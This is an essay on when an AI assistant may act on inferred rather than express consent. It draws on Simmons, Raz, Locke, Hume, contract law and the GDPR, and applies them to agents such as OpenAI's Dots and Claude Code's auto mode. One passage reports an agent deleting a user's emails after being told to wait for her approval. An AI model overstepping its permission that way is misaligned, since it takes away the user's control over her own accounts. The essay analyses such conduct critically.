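# When an AI system may act on inferred rather than given consent

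## What consent does, and what it means to infer it

To consent is to give another person permission to do something they would otherwise have no right to do. A patient may consent to an operation, for example, or a householder to a police search. Most important permissions are express, meaning that they are given in words or by a deliberate gesture such as a raised hand. But people also act every day on permission that nobody has expressed. A guest takes a second biscuit, and a secretary who knows her employer's habits reschedules a lunch without asking first.

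AI assistants built on the language models behind chatbots can now operate other software. They can read a mailbox, fill in web forms and pay with a stored card. Some of them take unrequested actions, meaning actions that nobody specifically asked for, and a common defence of such an action is that the user agreed to it without expressly saying so. Philosophers and lawyers debated such defences long before there were computers, chiefly over whether citizens have agreed to their governments and what doctors may do to patients who cannot speak. Inferred consent is an umbrella term for all of these defences, covering any claim to consent that rests on evidence other than express consent to the action itself.

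### A power to change what others may do

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's mower from her open shed on Saturday morning without asking. He wrongs her, even if he returns it clean and with a full tank. If she had told him on Friday evening, "Take the mower tomorrow," he would not wrong her by taking it, even if everything else were the same. She would have used what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change rights and duties by an act meant to change them. Promising is the other familiar example. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal theorist Heidi Hurd distinguishes the two: a promise creates obligations for the person who makes it, while consent creates rights for somebody else.

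The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) built this into a definition in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. On his definition, a person who consents gives someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only she is free to act. She does this by suitably expressing her intention to give that right, and she takes on an obligation not to interfere when the other person uses it. In the mower example, she can consent to his borrowing her own mower but not the mower of the family opposite. She permits his action, whereas a promise can hardly ever concern anyone's actions but the promiser's own. Unless she withdraws her permission, she may not stop him by padlocking the shed on Saturday.

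Her consent also has limits. It removes only her own complaint, so if he mows at six in the morning he still wrongs the people asleep next door. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes valid consent as consent that succeeds in waiving a right. A person can waive only the rights she has. Consent also has a scope, which is the set of actions it covers. "Take the mower tomorrow" lets him take the mower tomorrow but not her car, and it probably does not let him lend the mower to his brother.

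Philosophers disagree about two parts of Simmons's definition, and both disagreements affect what someone inferring consent must look for. The first is about whether consent must be expressed. Hurd holds that consent is a state of mind, and *Permissive consent* counts her among the defenders of "mentalism", the view that the right kind of mental act is enough to give permission. Suppose the neighbour decides that he may have the mower but tells no one. On the mentalist view he already has her permission, though he has no way of knowing it, while on Simmons's view he does not have it yet. Mentalism is of limited help to a machine that is skilled at guessing what people think, because the mental act must actually have taken place. If the neighbour has never thought about lending the mower, she has not consented on either view, even if she would gladly lend it.

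The other disagreement is about intention. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that people can consent without aiming to take on any obligation. His example, recounted on the web page *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, is a park with a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. Visitors typically enter to enjoy the park, not to bind themselves. Raz's own definition, from 1986, therefore requires a belief rather than the intention that Simmons requires. A person consents by any act or omission she undertakes believing that it will change another's normative situation, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. This test is easier to meet, though a visitor who never saw the notice would still not meet it. The difference between the two definitions matters most where a company says that people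 agreed to something by using its product.

### What makes consent valid

Consent binds only if it meets certain conditions. The medical literature, where these conditions have been studied most, usually lists three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as "sufficiently capacitated, informed, and voluntary". A person has capacity, or competence, if she can understand and decide, which a small child or a very drunk adult cannot. She is informed if she knows the facts that matter to the choice. Her consent is voluntary if nobody extracted it by threats or similar pressure. Simmons gives a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). He adds that the person must intend to consent, and that what she consents to must be acceptable, so an agreement to become someone's slave binds nobody. On his account, consent is not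 sufficiently informed if the person was deceived or if, through no fault of her own, she didn't know a crucial fact. Exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage, like threats, can make consent involuntary.

Of the three standard conditions for consent, information is the one AI assistants make hardest to meet. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that companies may steer an assistant toward their own interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose the conflict. Amazon does not tell users of its shopping agent how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Users may also never see the options an agent passed over. Someone who lets an assistant choose her purchases without knowing whose profits influence the choice may well lack a crucial fact through no fault of her own. Her permission is then doubtful even if she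 gave it explicitly.

An appeal to consent can fail because nobody consented or because the consent does not bind. Simmons remarks that a person can consent insincerely but not unintentionally, so a phone that registers a tap on "Allow" from inside a coat pocket has recorded no consent. A user who taps "Allow" after reading a misleading description of what will follow does consent, but her consent does not bind. Doubts about express consent are mostly about whether it binds. Inferred consent raises both doubts, and whether the person consented comes first, since there is no use in asking whether a permission was well informed if nobody gave it.

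### What assistants now do unasked

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a line of personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. At the launch, its chief executive compared giving work to a dot with giving it to a chief of staff (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). On 2 December the company opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask", and gives the example of a dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats, and OpenAI is working on dots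 that take notes and start follow-ups during a meeting (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The main rival is Muse, from Facebook's owner, Meta. Muse's background jobs include haggling with insurers by telephone and cancelling streaming subscriptions that the user no longer watches, according to an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse*, 2026).

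The companies do ask for approval before many of these actions. If a dot notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, it checks the shop's price-match policy but starts the refund request only once the user approves. Keverenge reports that users still approve every purchase. Meta released a version of Muse for small businesses on the day OpenAI launched Dots. That version sends no messages, publishes no posts and completes no purchases without approval, according to another Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI现场翻车，发布个人AI助手Dots迎战Meta Muse，但是*.

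How often the question comes up depends partly on settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a scale for connected apps that runs from "Always ask", through permission to read and permission for low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a file and spending money. A user who picks the low-risk setting gives express consent once to a class of future actions she has not seen, and the company's software decides which actions belong to that class. The question is then whether a particular action falls within the scope of her consent. Genasci Smith and her co-authors describe the same range across the industry, from agents that pause before each step to agents that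 run whole workflows unsupervised, and note that where an agent falls is a design choice that the developer, the deployer or the user may make.

Some failures can be judged without a theory of inferred consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted emails from her inbox anyway. She had expressly withheld permission, so there was nothing to infer. Cases in which the user has said neither yes nor no are harder. Altman's comparison to a chief of staff fits these cases, though perhaps not in the way he meant. A good chief of staff does a great deal without asking because the two people have worked together for years and both understand the job, while a user who has only recently connected her mailbox has given the agent neither that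 history nor that understanding.

### Four claims under one name

OpenAI's announcement mentions a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Suppose an assistant does this for the organiser without a word from her: it emails two volunteers and swaps their Saturdays. She finds out and is annoyed, and somebody replies that she consented. The reply could mean any of four things:

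- "She consented silently." The assistant told her what it was about to do, and she let it pass.
- "She consented by using the service." She signed up for a product that rearranges things, and she kept it switched on.
- "Her earlier instruction covers this." Last week she told it to sort out the rota.
- "She would consent if asked." Nobody put it to her, but she would have said yes.

In a product meeting these slide into one another easily. They are claims about different facts, however, and different facts would refute them.

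To claim that the organiser consented by silence is to claim that she was notified and did not object before the deadline. If that is true, her consent is as real as any other. Simmons argues that "tacit" describes only how a person expresses consent, and that tacit consent binds as fully as spoken consent, though he sets strict conditions on when silence counts. The organiser can defeat the claim by showing that the message went to her spam folder. The claim that she consented by using the service is also based on something she did, since she signed up and kept using it. The dispute is over whether doing so can express consent to this swap. If she gave an earlier instruction, no one doubts that she expressly consented to something, and the dispute is over whether "sort out the rota" covers writing to volunteers in her name.

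All three of these are claims that consent exists, whereas someone who says the organiser would consent if asked concedes that it does not. This claim describes no act of hers, even a silent one, so she cannot rebut it by protesting that she never agreed. She can ask why her likely answer should count as an actual one. There may be a good reply, and Simmons himself allows that treating an unconscious accident victim can count as justified by consent if the victim would have agreed had he been able to. But the reply needs its own argument about what this kind of hypothetical consent is worth, and someone who says "she consented" when they mean "she would have" skips that argument.

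Capable assistants make the confusion more tempting because of the kind of evidence they collect. Say the organiser has approved the last twelve swaps that the assistant proposed. That is good evidence that she would approve the thirteenth. It is no evidence at all that she has approved it, and twelve hundred approvals would leave the matter where it was. A longer record supports a better prediction of her answer, while the act of answering is still missing. (The twelve approvals might also show that she and the assistant have come to an understanding about swaps in general. That would be a claim about an earlier permission and its scope, and it would need evidence that she meant them so.)

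### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular actions, and four invented ones cover most of the ground.

At 2 pm, an assistant writes to its user that, unless she objects by 5 pm, it will move tomorrow's meeting with a supplier to Monday. She hasn't replied by 5 pm, so the assistant moves the meeting.

Another assistant has access to its user's bank statements and email. It finds that he pays $14 a month for a language course he doesn't seem to have opened since March, and it cancels the subscription.

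Six people from two companies meet by video. One of them has an AI assistant that records the conversation, writes up notes and sends them to everyone invited. The other five have never dealt with it.

While a woman is under general anaesthetic for a four-hour operation, a series of transfers starts going from her bank account to a payee she has never used. The pattern looks like fraud to her AI assistant, so it freezes the account, which also blocks the rent payment due that afternoon.

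## When silence counts as consent

The assistant that moved the supplier meeting has a reasonable defense because it told its user what it was going to do, gave her three hours to object, and received no objection. People often change each other's plans this way. Simmons thinks tacit consent is fairly common outside politics, and his example also involves moving a meeting.

### Chairman Jones and the five conditions

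At the end of a board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday time, and that everyone must attend. He asks, "Any objections?" and nobody speaks. In Simmons's view, every member has now consented by staying silent. This consent gives Jones a right to reschedule that he normally lacks, and it obliges the members to attend on Tuesday. If he had called for ayes and noes, shouting "aye" would have had the same effect.

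The example assumes that no member was asleep or failed to hear. Simmons turns assumptions like these into five conditions, all of which must hold for silence to be a "sign of consent". He uses that term for behaviour that in its context expresses an intention to consent.

1. It must be perfectly clear that consent is appropriate in the situation, and the person must be aware of this. She has to be awake and to know what is happening. Otherwise she may be silent because she has not grasped the situation.
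2. There must be a definite period, of reasonable length, in which somebody invites objections or they are clearly appropriate, and she must know or learn how to make one. Otherwise she may be silent because she does not know the procedure.
3. The point after which an objection comes too late must be obvious, or somebody must make it clear to her. Otherwise she may be silent because she thinks she still has time.
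4. The accepted way of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy. Otherwise she may be silent because she is unable to object.
5. Objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences for her. Otherwise she may be silent because she cannot afford to object.

Simmons thinks the first three conditions are enough in most circumstances. He adds the last two because he goes on to ask whether citizens consent to their governments by staying in the country. He illustrates them with variations on the boardroom example. In one, Jones asks anyone who objects to say so "by lopping off his arm at the elbow", which violates conditions 4 and 5. In another, tradition allows directors to dissent only by doing a perfect back handspring. This is harmless, but most directors can't do it, so it violates condition 4 alone. In a third, Jones is also the local magistrate, and anyone who objects loses her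 job and goes to prison. She could easily raise her hand, but the penalty violates condition 5. The same condition rules out consent in Hume's example of a man who wakes up aboard a ship and can leave only by leaping into the sea.

Silence out of ordinary awkwardness still counts as consent. A director consents even if she keeps quiet because Jones makes her nervous or because he might refuse her a lift to the station. Simmons is less sure about a director who keeps quiet for fear of prison. Either she consents but her consent does not bind her, or she does not consent at all. She has no obligation in either case, and Simmons chooses the second description while admitting that he does not know how to settle the matter.

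He also waives the conditions in one case, when the person confirms that she meant her silence as consent. Suppose the notice about the supplier meeting had named no deadline, and the user writes at six, "I saw it, that's why I didn't answer." The missing deadline then no longer matters. But if she writes "Oh, that's fine" on first learning of the change, she is only not complaining, which doesn't confirm that she meant her silence as consent.

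### Whether silence is the consent or evidence of it

Simmons's conditions rest on the view that consent is an intention one person expresses to another. On this view, silence counts as consent only when it expresses that intention, and silence the person is not aware of never does. Simmons insists on the intention because it protects people from consenting by accident. Consent is an attractive basis for obligation because it keeps people from becoming bound unknowingly or against their will, and accidental consent would remove that protection. If Simmons is right, anyone who builds an assistant that acts on silence needs reason to think the user saw the message and deliberately did not object.

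If consent is a state of mind, each board member consented when she made up her mind, and her silence is only Jones's evidence that she did. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) defines consent as the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and treats any outward sign as evidence of that state. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that a promise has to reach the person it is made to, but deny that consent does. In one of their cases, Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. If Jane's permission is her own decision, Jim has it, whatever Ken told him.

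When an assistant acts on silence, this view separates whether the user had permitted the act from whether anyone deserves blame. Hurd distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability in the same way. A person can act with permission he has no good reason to believe he has, or act in good faith on permission that doesn't exist. The view is attractive to a developer because silence becomes one piece of evidence among many, and a year of the user's correspondence may be better evidence than three hours without a reply. But the user must actually have made a decision, and a message she has not opened cannot have prompted one.

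*Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) defends the rival view that consent always requires some public behaviour, and requires communication when the stakes are high. Dougherty replies that Jane's instruction to Ken was itself public behaviour that expressed her decision. His example of silence is a sexual encounter between a shy man and a shy woman. Both are willing but do nothing to show it, and the man assumes that the woman would refuse if she were unwilling. Dougherty holds that failing to protest is too ambiguous to count as consent here, so the encounter is wrong, though much less wrong than if one of them had been unwilling. Similarly, in smaller matters, an assistant that moves a meeting without permission does something worse if the user wanted to keep the original time than if she would gladly have changed it, but she did not permit the move in either case.

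Raz's definition requires a belief rather than an intention, so it can give a different result from Simmons's account for a very common kind of user. She reads the notice at ten past two, thinks "it'll move it if I don't answer", and goes back to her spreadsheet, with no particular aim of giving anyone a right. On Simmons's account it is unclear whether she expressed an intention at all, but on Raz's she consents, provided she has the beliefs he requires about what her silence will do and how others will take it. A developer who follows Raz has to make sure that users know what their silence will do, which is easier than getting them to form an intention.

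Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, disputes that the silent person must know even this much. In a variation on Simmons's boardroom case, a director is daydreaming when Jones makes his announcement, clearly and audibly, and asks for objections. The director says nothing. When he later hears about Tuesday, it would be quite normal to tell him, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward sees nothing in the meaning of "consent" that rules this out, and notes that the case also counts against Raz's view, since the daydreamer has no beliefs about the announcement.

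Simmons's argument about protection does not persuade Edward either. He thinks people would still have considerable protection if they counted as consenting only when they were responsible for giving the sign. The daydreamer is responsible, because he could have listened. Finally, Edward points out that those who insist consent must be intentional agree that intentional consent can change people's rights. He asks why a director could not then agree, on joining the board, that his silence after a clear proposal will count as consent whatever he intends.

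The daydreamer seems to have no excuse for missing Tuesday's meeting, but that doesn't mean he consented to it. Directors have a duty to pay attention at board meetings, and he may be bound to attend because he joined a board that makes decisions this way. If so, Edward's last argument is the strongest of the three, because the director's earlier agreement is what binds him. The example then gives little support to a company that wants to act on silence, because someone who installs an assistant doesn't owe it any attention unless she has agreed to give it some.

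Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, reaches a conclusion similar to Edward's by asking what consent is for. Arnold asks Beth, a conscientious surgeon, to perform an operation that would improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. If his permission depended on a hidden state of mind, no signed form could assure Beth that she had it, and she might reasonably decline to operate. So for Bolinger, communicating consent is enough, even without the intention to consent. But it must be public knowledge in the relevant community that the behaviour signals consent, and people must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. The recipient must also act on her best evidence. She must not rely on the signal if that evidence suggests it is misleading, and she has to ask if a mistake would seriously harm the other person and asking is easy.

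Bolinger's distinction between two kinds of mistake applies directly to software. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. The doctor's belief is rational, but the operation wrongs the patient, who is owed compensation. She bears part of the responsibility only if she caused the mistake by doing something that publicly signals consent. An assistant that correctly calculates that silence means yes nineteen times in twenty will be in the doctor's position the twentieth time. Even if the calculation excuses the developer, it does not make the user responsible for the mistake.

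Di Nucci takes the most permissive view in *Consent ain't anything*, arguing that consent requires neither an attitude nor an action. The absence of dissent is enough, provided the person had real access to dissent. For example, Di Nucci counts it as consent when a parent watches football while a teenage daughter talks about where she is going tonight, and the parent forms no opinion but would speak up on hearing the wrong thing. Banks and phone companies change their terms of use, often every month, and customers seldom read the changes. Di Nucci counts that indifference as consent too.

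Di Nucci's best argument is that silence reveals little about what a person intends. Anna and Lena read that Austria will now treat people as organ donors unless they opt out. Anna decides not to opt out, while Lena wants to find out more first. Both die in a car crash the next morning. They behaved identically, but only Anna seems to have consented intentionally, so anyone who claims that they tacitly consented has to presume what they were thinking. An assistant is in much the same position at 5 pm. But the argument is less damaging to Simmons than it seems. Lena was silent because she thought she had time, and his third condition is meant to exclude such cases. His conditions cannot show what a silent person was thinking, but each removes a common reason for being silent without consenting, which makes it much safer to presume consent.

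### The meeting at five o'clock

Suppose first that the user is at her desk all afternoon and reads the notice when it appears on her screen at 2 pm. The meeting is hers to move, and the words "unless you object" make it clear that the assistant is asking her permission, not just reporting a change, so condition 1 holds. She has three hours and can answer in the same window, which satisfies condition 2, and the notice states the deadline, which satisfies condition 3. Replying "no" is easy enough to satisfy condition 4. If she does, the meeting stays where it was, so condition 5 holds.

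This is close to the best case for treating silence as consent, and on Simmons's account the assistant may do so. But she may have read the notice at two, meant to think about it, and forgotten it by four. All five conditions would still hold, even though she intended nothing by her silence. Simmons would have to say that she gave no consent, however reasonable it was to think otherwise, while Edward would say that she did, because the lapse was her own. The assistant can easily make forgetting much less likely with a reminder at a quarter to five, or a message that stays on the screen until she deals with it. If a move to Monday would lose her the supplier, Bolinger's rule about serious mistakes applies, and the assistant should wait for a yes.

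If she is instead on a flight from half past one to six, with no internet connection, she does not know that anyone wants her consent, so condition 1 fails. She has no time in which to object and knows of no deadline, so conditions 2 and 3 fail too. Condition 4 fails because the one-word reply that was easy at her desk is now as far out of reach as the handspring. Only condition 5 holds, since objecting would have done her no harm if she could have done it.

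The theories that disagreed about the daydreamer agree that the passenger has not consented. She has no intention or belief concerning the meeting, and she has made no decision about it. Unlike the daydreamer, who was responsible for missing the announcement, she isn't responsible for missing the message. Even on Di Nucci's permissive test she doesn't consent, because she had no way to dissent. The case is damaging for an assistant because it could often have found out that she couldn't respond. Her boarding pass is in the mailbox it reads, and the flight is in the calendar it manages. Jones, looking round a table, might well miss a director who has drifted off, but an assistant that counts the passenger's silence as consent does so despite having her flight times in its records.

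In the third version she is back at her desk, but the notice is one of forty that day, or one every twelve minutes over eight hours. Each has a clear deadline and an easy way to object. Condition 1 fails first, because she knows that notices keep arriving but may not know about this one. This problem already affects prompts that require a click, and a notice that treats silence as consent doesn't require even that. In tests that Anthropic reported with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

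Simmons wrote Condition 4 with a single objection in mind. Bolinger measures the burden of avoiding a signal more broadly, as what a person would have to give up, over her whole life, to avoid it every time she does not consent. If it takes half a minute to read a notice and decide, forty notices a day take twenty minutes, which she spends checking that her assistant does nothing she would mind. She is free to object to any one notice, but to object to everything she dislikes, she has to do this work every day.

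The developer controls the number of notices. An assistant could gather the day's proposals into one list at four o'clock, or skip most of the changes. It could also ask her once, on Monday, whether silence may count as a yes for moving internal meetings. If she agrees, she has made the kind of advance agreement Edward describes, and the assistant's permission comes from what she said on Monday.

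### What courts and lawmakers have made of silence

In 1862, an English court considered a notice much like the assistant's. Paul Felthouse thought he had agreed to buy a horse from his nephew John for £30, but John thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. Paul wrote offering to split the difference and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John did not answer, but he told the auctioneer who was about to sell his farming stock to leave the horse out. The auctioneer forgot and sold it. Paul sued the auctioneer, and to win he had to show that he already owned the horse when it was sold.

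The uncle lost. In his judgment for the Court of Common Pleas in *Felthouse v Bindley*, Justice Willes accepted that his nephew John had privately decided to sell on the uncle's terms. But John had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale on him unless he wrote to refuse. John's private decision and his silence were therefore not enough to transfer the horse. Those who think consent is a state of mind can accept this result, since a sale binds both sides and resembles a promise, which Alexander and his co-authors agree has to be communicated. The decision is also narrower than it may seem. Justice Keating remarked that there would probably have been "some difficulty" if the dispute had been between uncle and nephew.

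The uncle's letter largely satisfies Simmons's conditions. John had evidently read it, and he could have refused by post at no risk to himself. The letter is weakest on condition 3, because it set 25 March as the last day for sending the horse but gave no deadline for objecting. Even with such a deadline, the uncle would have lost for the reason Willes gave, which is that a person cannot make someone else responsible for refusing merely by writing to him. This makes explicit a requirement that Simmons leaves implicit, that whoever announces that silence will count as consent must be entitled to do so. Jones is entitled because boards work this way and the directors joined one. An assistant that sends "unless you object" on its first day, to someone who never agreed to be managed by notices, lacks that entitlement, as the uncle did.

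European data protection law is stricter still. The General Data Protection Regulation defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, one of the regulation's introductory explanatory paragraphs, states, "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent" (European Union, *GDPR Recitals*, 2016). The directors in Jones's boardroom could agree to a Tuesday meeting by keeping quiet, but they could not consent that way to a company's use of their personal data.

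The leading case arose from a prize draw that the German company Planet49 ran on the website dein-macbook.de in September 2013. The entry form had two checkboxes below the fields for name and address. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to send them advertising. The second was already ticked. Unless the entrant removed the tick, it allowed Planet49 to place cookies, small files that would track the entrant's visits to the websites of advertising partners.

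In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a user who left a pre-ticked box ticked had not validly consented to cookies. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises the court's reasoning in *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019): it is impossible to establish objectively whether such a user has consented, because she may have ignored the message entirely. According to the court's press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019), pressing the button to enter the company's lottery was not consent to cookies either, because consent must be specific.

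The court faced the same difficulty Di Nucci raises with Anna and Lena, but while Di Nucci accepts silence as consent from anyone with a fair chance to object, the court accepts it from nobody. This makes sense for a rule that has to cover every website in Europe, even if Simmons is right about boardrooms. Jones can look around the room, but a website can't check the five conditions for each visitor. An assistant is somewhere in between, because it has one user and a good deal of information about her.

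The European rule covers only personal data and what companies store on people's devices, and consent is just one of several grounds on which a company may lawfully process data. It does not settle whether an assistant may move a meeting. But recital 32 gives "choosing technical settings" as an example of behaviour that can count as consent. A user who chooses a setting herself has done something, while a user who leaves alone a setting the company changed is closer to the lottery entrant who left the tick in the box.

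### A notice from August 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's machine. By default, it used to ask for approval as it went. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code carries out the other actions without asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

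How the change reached people depended on what they had done before:

| Users | What the announcement provided for |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users who had never set a default | A notice inside the product, after which new sessions start in auto mode |
| Users who had chosen a different default | Possibly a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch |
| Users with a pinned default, or whose Team administrator had set one | No change |
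| Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode stays optional for now, with a plan to make it the default in the coming month |

Users can refuse auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab on the command line or picking another mode from a menu in the desktop app. Administrators can set a default for their whole organisation with `defaultMode`, or turn auto mode off with `disableAutoMode`.

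Anthropic defended the switch on the grounds that the classifier had done at least as well as human approval in its tests, and that people could leave long tasks running. It did not describe the switch as something users agree to. So anyone who claims that a user in the first row consented has to count her not switching back as consent.

Conditions 4 and 5 are met, because Shift+Tab is an easy way to dissent and pressing it merely brings back the user's old prompts. Condition 3 holds in an unusual way, because she can refuse at any time. But this also means that there is no moment at which her silence counts as consent. Meanwhile the agent acts, and switching back later does not undo what it has already done.

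Conditions 1 and 2 are doubtful. Jones asked for objections, but the announcement promised users a notice that something would happen. A programmer who dismisses a banner while trying to fix a bug may know that a feature has changed without realising that she is being treated as having given up her say over individual commands. The announcement explains how to refuse, but she may never read it. If the notice inside the product states plainly what will now happen without her approval and which key prevents it, and she reads it and carries on, her silence could reasonably count as consent to the new mode. A notice that only mentions a new feature would not be enough.

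Anthropic left auto mode optional for large customers to give their administrators "time to review the change". There is a case for giving administrators more time, since each answers for hundreds of people. But an individual also needs to review the change before her silence can count as consent, and she had a week at most. Anthropic followed a similar pattern in its October 22 update to the announcement, which said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users, while administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

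Under the European approach to consent, the user in the first row has done nothing that could count as consent, whatever the notice said. A user who turns on auto mode herself has chosen a technical setting, which can count. Anthropic already planned to ask for that choice in a one-time prompt to people who had set another default. Showing the same prompt to everyone else would have gotten an answer from them too, so Anthropic would not have had to rely on their silence.

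## Whether using a service means agreeing to what it does

A programmer who dismisses the notice about auto mode and goes back to work keeps giving Claude Code instructions and using the results. Someone defending the switch could therefore argue that she agreed by using the product, whatever her silence meant. Someone might make the same argument to the volunteer organiser about her swapped shifts. The best-known argument of this kind is about roads.

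### Locke's highway

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Hardly anyone has sworn allegiance, so Locke needed some other act of consent that nearly everyone performs. In section 119 he argues that anyone who owns or uses any part of a country tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. This applies to someone who owns land there, takes a room for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway", and in effect to anyone who is in the territory at all.

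Locke held that the obligation created by tacit consent "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so a landowner who has given no other consent may sell it and join another commonwealth. Foreigners who live quietly under a government all their lives must obey it, but they don't become members of the society, because only an express promise can make them members. Locke compares them to a guest who stays with a family and follows the rules of the house while he is there.

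Even so, Locke infers a lot from someone walking down a road. Simmons objects that Locke's account lets an observer infer consent from what a person does, whatever the person meant by it. If living in a country counts as consent, people who live under tyrants consent to them too. Simmons thinks Locke can partly avoid this problem, because Locke held that consent to a tyrant isn't binding. But the tyrant's subjects would still have consented, merely by living there. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked why Locke stressed consent so much if it was going to include everything people do. The same question arises if opening an app counts as consent to whatever the app does, since a user could then withhold consent only by not opening it.

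### Hume's replies

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume calls the people's consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, though the essay is often read as an attack on consent. He argues that governments have very seldom had that consent, so their authority must usually rest on something else. He also gives several reasons why merely staying in a country doesn't amount to consent.

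One of Hume's arguments is that we can infer consent from staying in a country only where a man "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, so it would be absurd to credit them with a choice they deny having made. This argument works even if the border is open and the fare is cheap, because someone who doesn't know he is choosing cannot express a choice by staying.

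Hume next argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who could leave only by drowning. He then imagines a prince who forbids emigration, as the Muscovites once did on pain of death. The law takes away his subjects' choice to leave, but nobody supposes that it ends their duty of allegiance. If they still owe allegiance, it can't have come from their choosing to stay.

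Lecture notes from Pomona College contrast the ship example with a case from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in which a dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon a fee to cure him. His only alternative is death, as it was for the man on the ship, but Hume says he must pay. Hume explains that a rule enforcing promises to surgeons is useful, while a rule enforcing promises to robbers is not. A plainer difference is that the surgeon didn't wound him. A lack of alternatives seems to count most heavily against consent when the person relying on the consent took the alternatives away.

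Hume also says that living in a country comes closest to real consent when a foreigner settles there "beforehand acquainted" with its prince, government and laws. The foreigner knows the terms and could have stayed away. A new subscriber who has read a clear account of what an assistant does unasked, and signs up for that reason, is in much the same position. Someone who subscribed two years ago, and whose assistant only recently gained the same powers, is not, because she signed up under different terms.

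Klein (2026), in *The Preamble in Hume's View*, explains that Hume replaced consent with convention. On Hume's account, people accept a government's authority roughly as they accept that "cup" means a cup, without ever having met to agree on it. Klein would reserve "consent" for real consent and use "acquiescence" where people merely go along with their rulers. The distinction is useful for software too, since figures on continued use are a good measure of acquiescence but not of consent.

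### Acts that only imply consent

Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent, which express an intention to consent, with acts that imply consent, and that political writers have repeated the mistake ever since. An act can imply consent in three ways, but the person has not consented in any of them.

1. The act may show that she has attitudes that would lead her to consent if someone asked.
2. It may commit her rationally to consenting, because it would be pointless or stupid unless she were prepared to. Simmons's example is a man who discourses at length on what an idiot anyone would be not to consent to the government.
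3. It may bind her morally to do what she would have had to do if she had consented. A woman who joins a game of baseball has not agreed, even tacitly, to obey the umpire, but many writers hold that by playing she becomes bound by his decisions.

Suppose the man whose assistant cancelled his language course had done all three. He had complained to his sister about paying for things he never uses, which suggests he would have said yes. He had posted a long review urging everyone to let their assistants cancel subscriptions they don't use, and would look foolish refusing now. He had also kept the money from two earlier cancellations. These facts affect how annoyed he is entitled to be, but none of them is permission to cancel the course.

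Simmons adds that people also use "consent" to mean an attitude of approval, which doesn't change anyone's rights. A spy may have consented to a government he is working to bring down, while a contented citizen may never have consented to it. Similarly, a user may give an assistant a five-star rating without having permitted a particular action it took.

### What a benefit can oblige someone to do

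Simmons traces the baseball player's obligation to the benefits of a shared arrangement, and he interprets Locke's highway example the same way. On his reading, Locke felt that it would be wrong for a traveller to enjoy the road and the protection of the laws while refusing to obey them. That may be a good argument, but it appeals to fairness or gratitude rather than consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls developed the fairness version, known as the principle of fair play. It holds that when people restrict their own freedom to keep a joint scheme going, those who accept its benefits owe them a share of the work.

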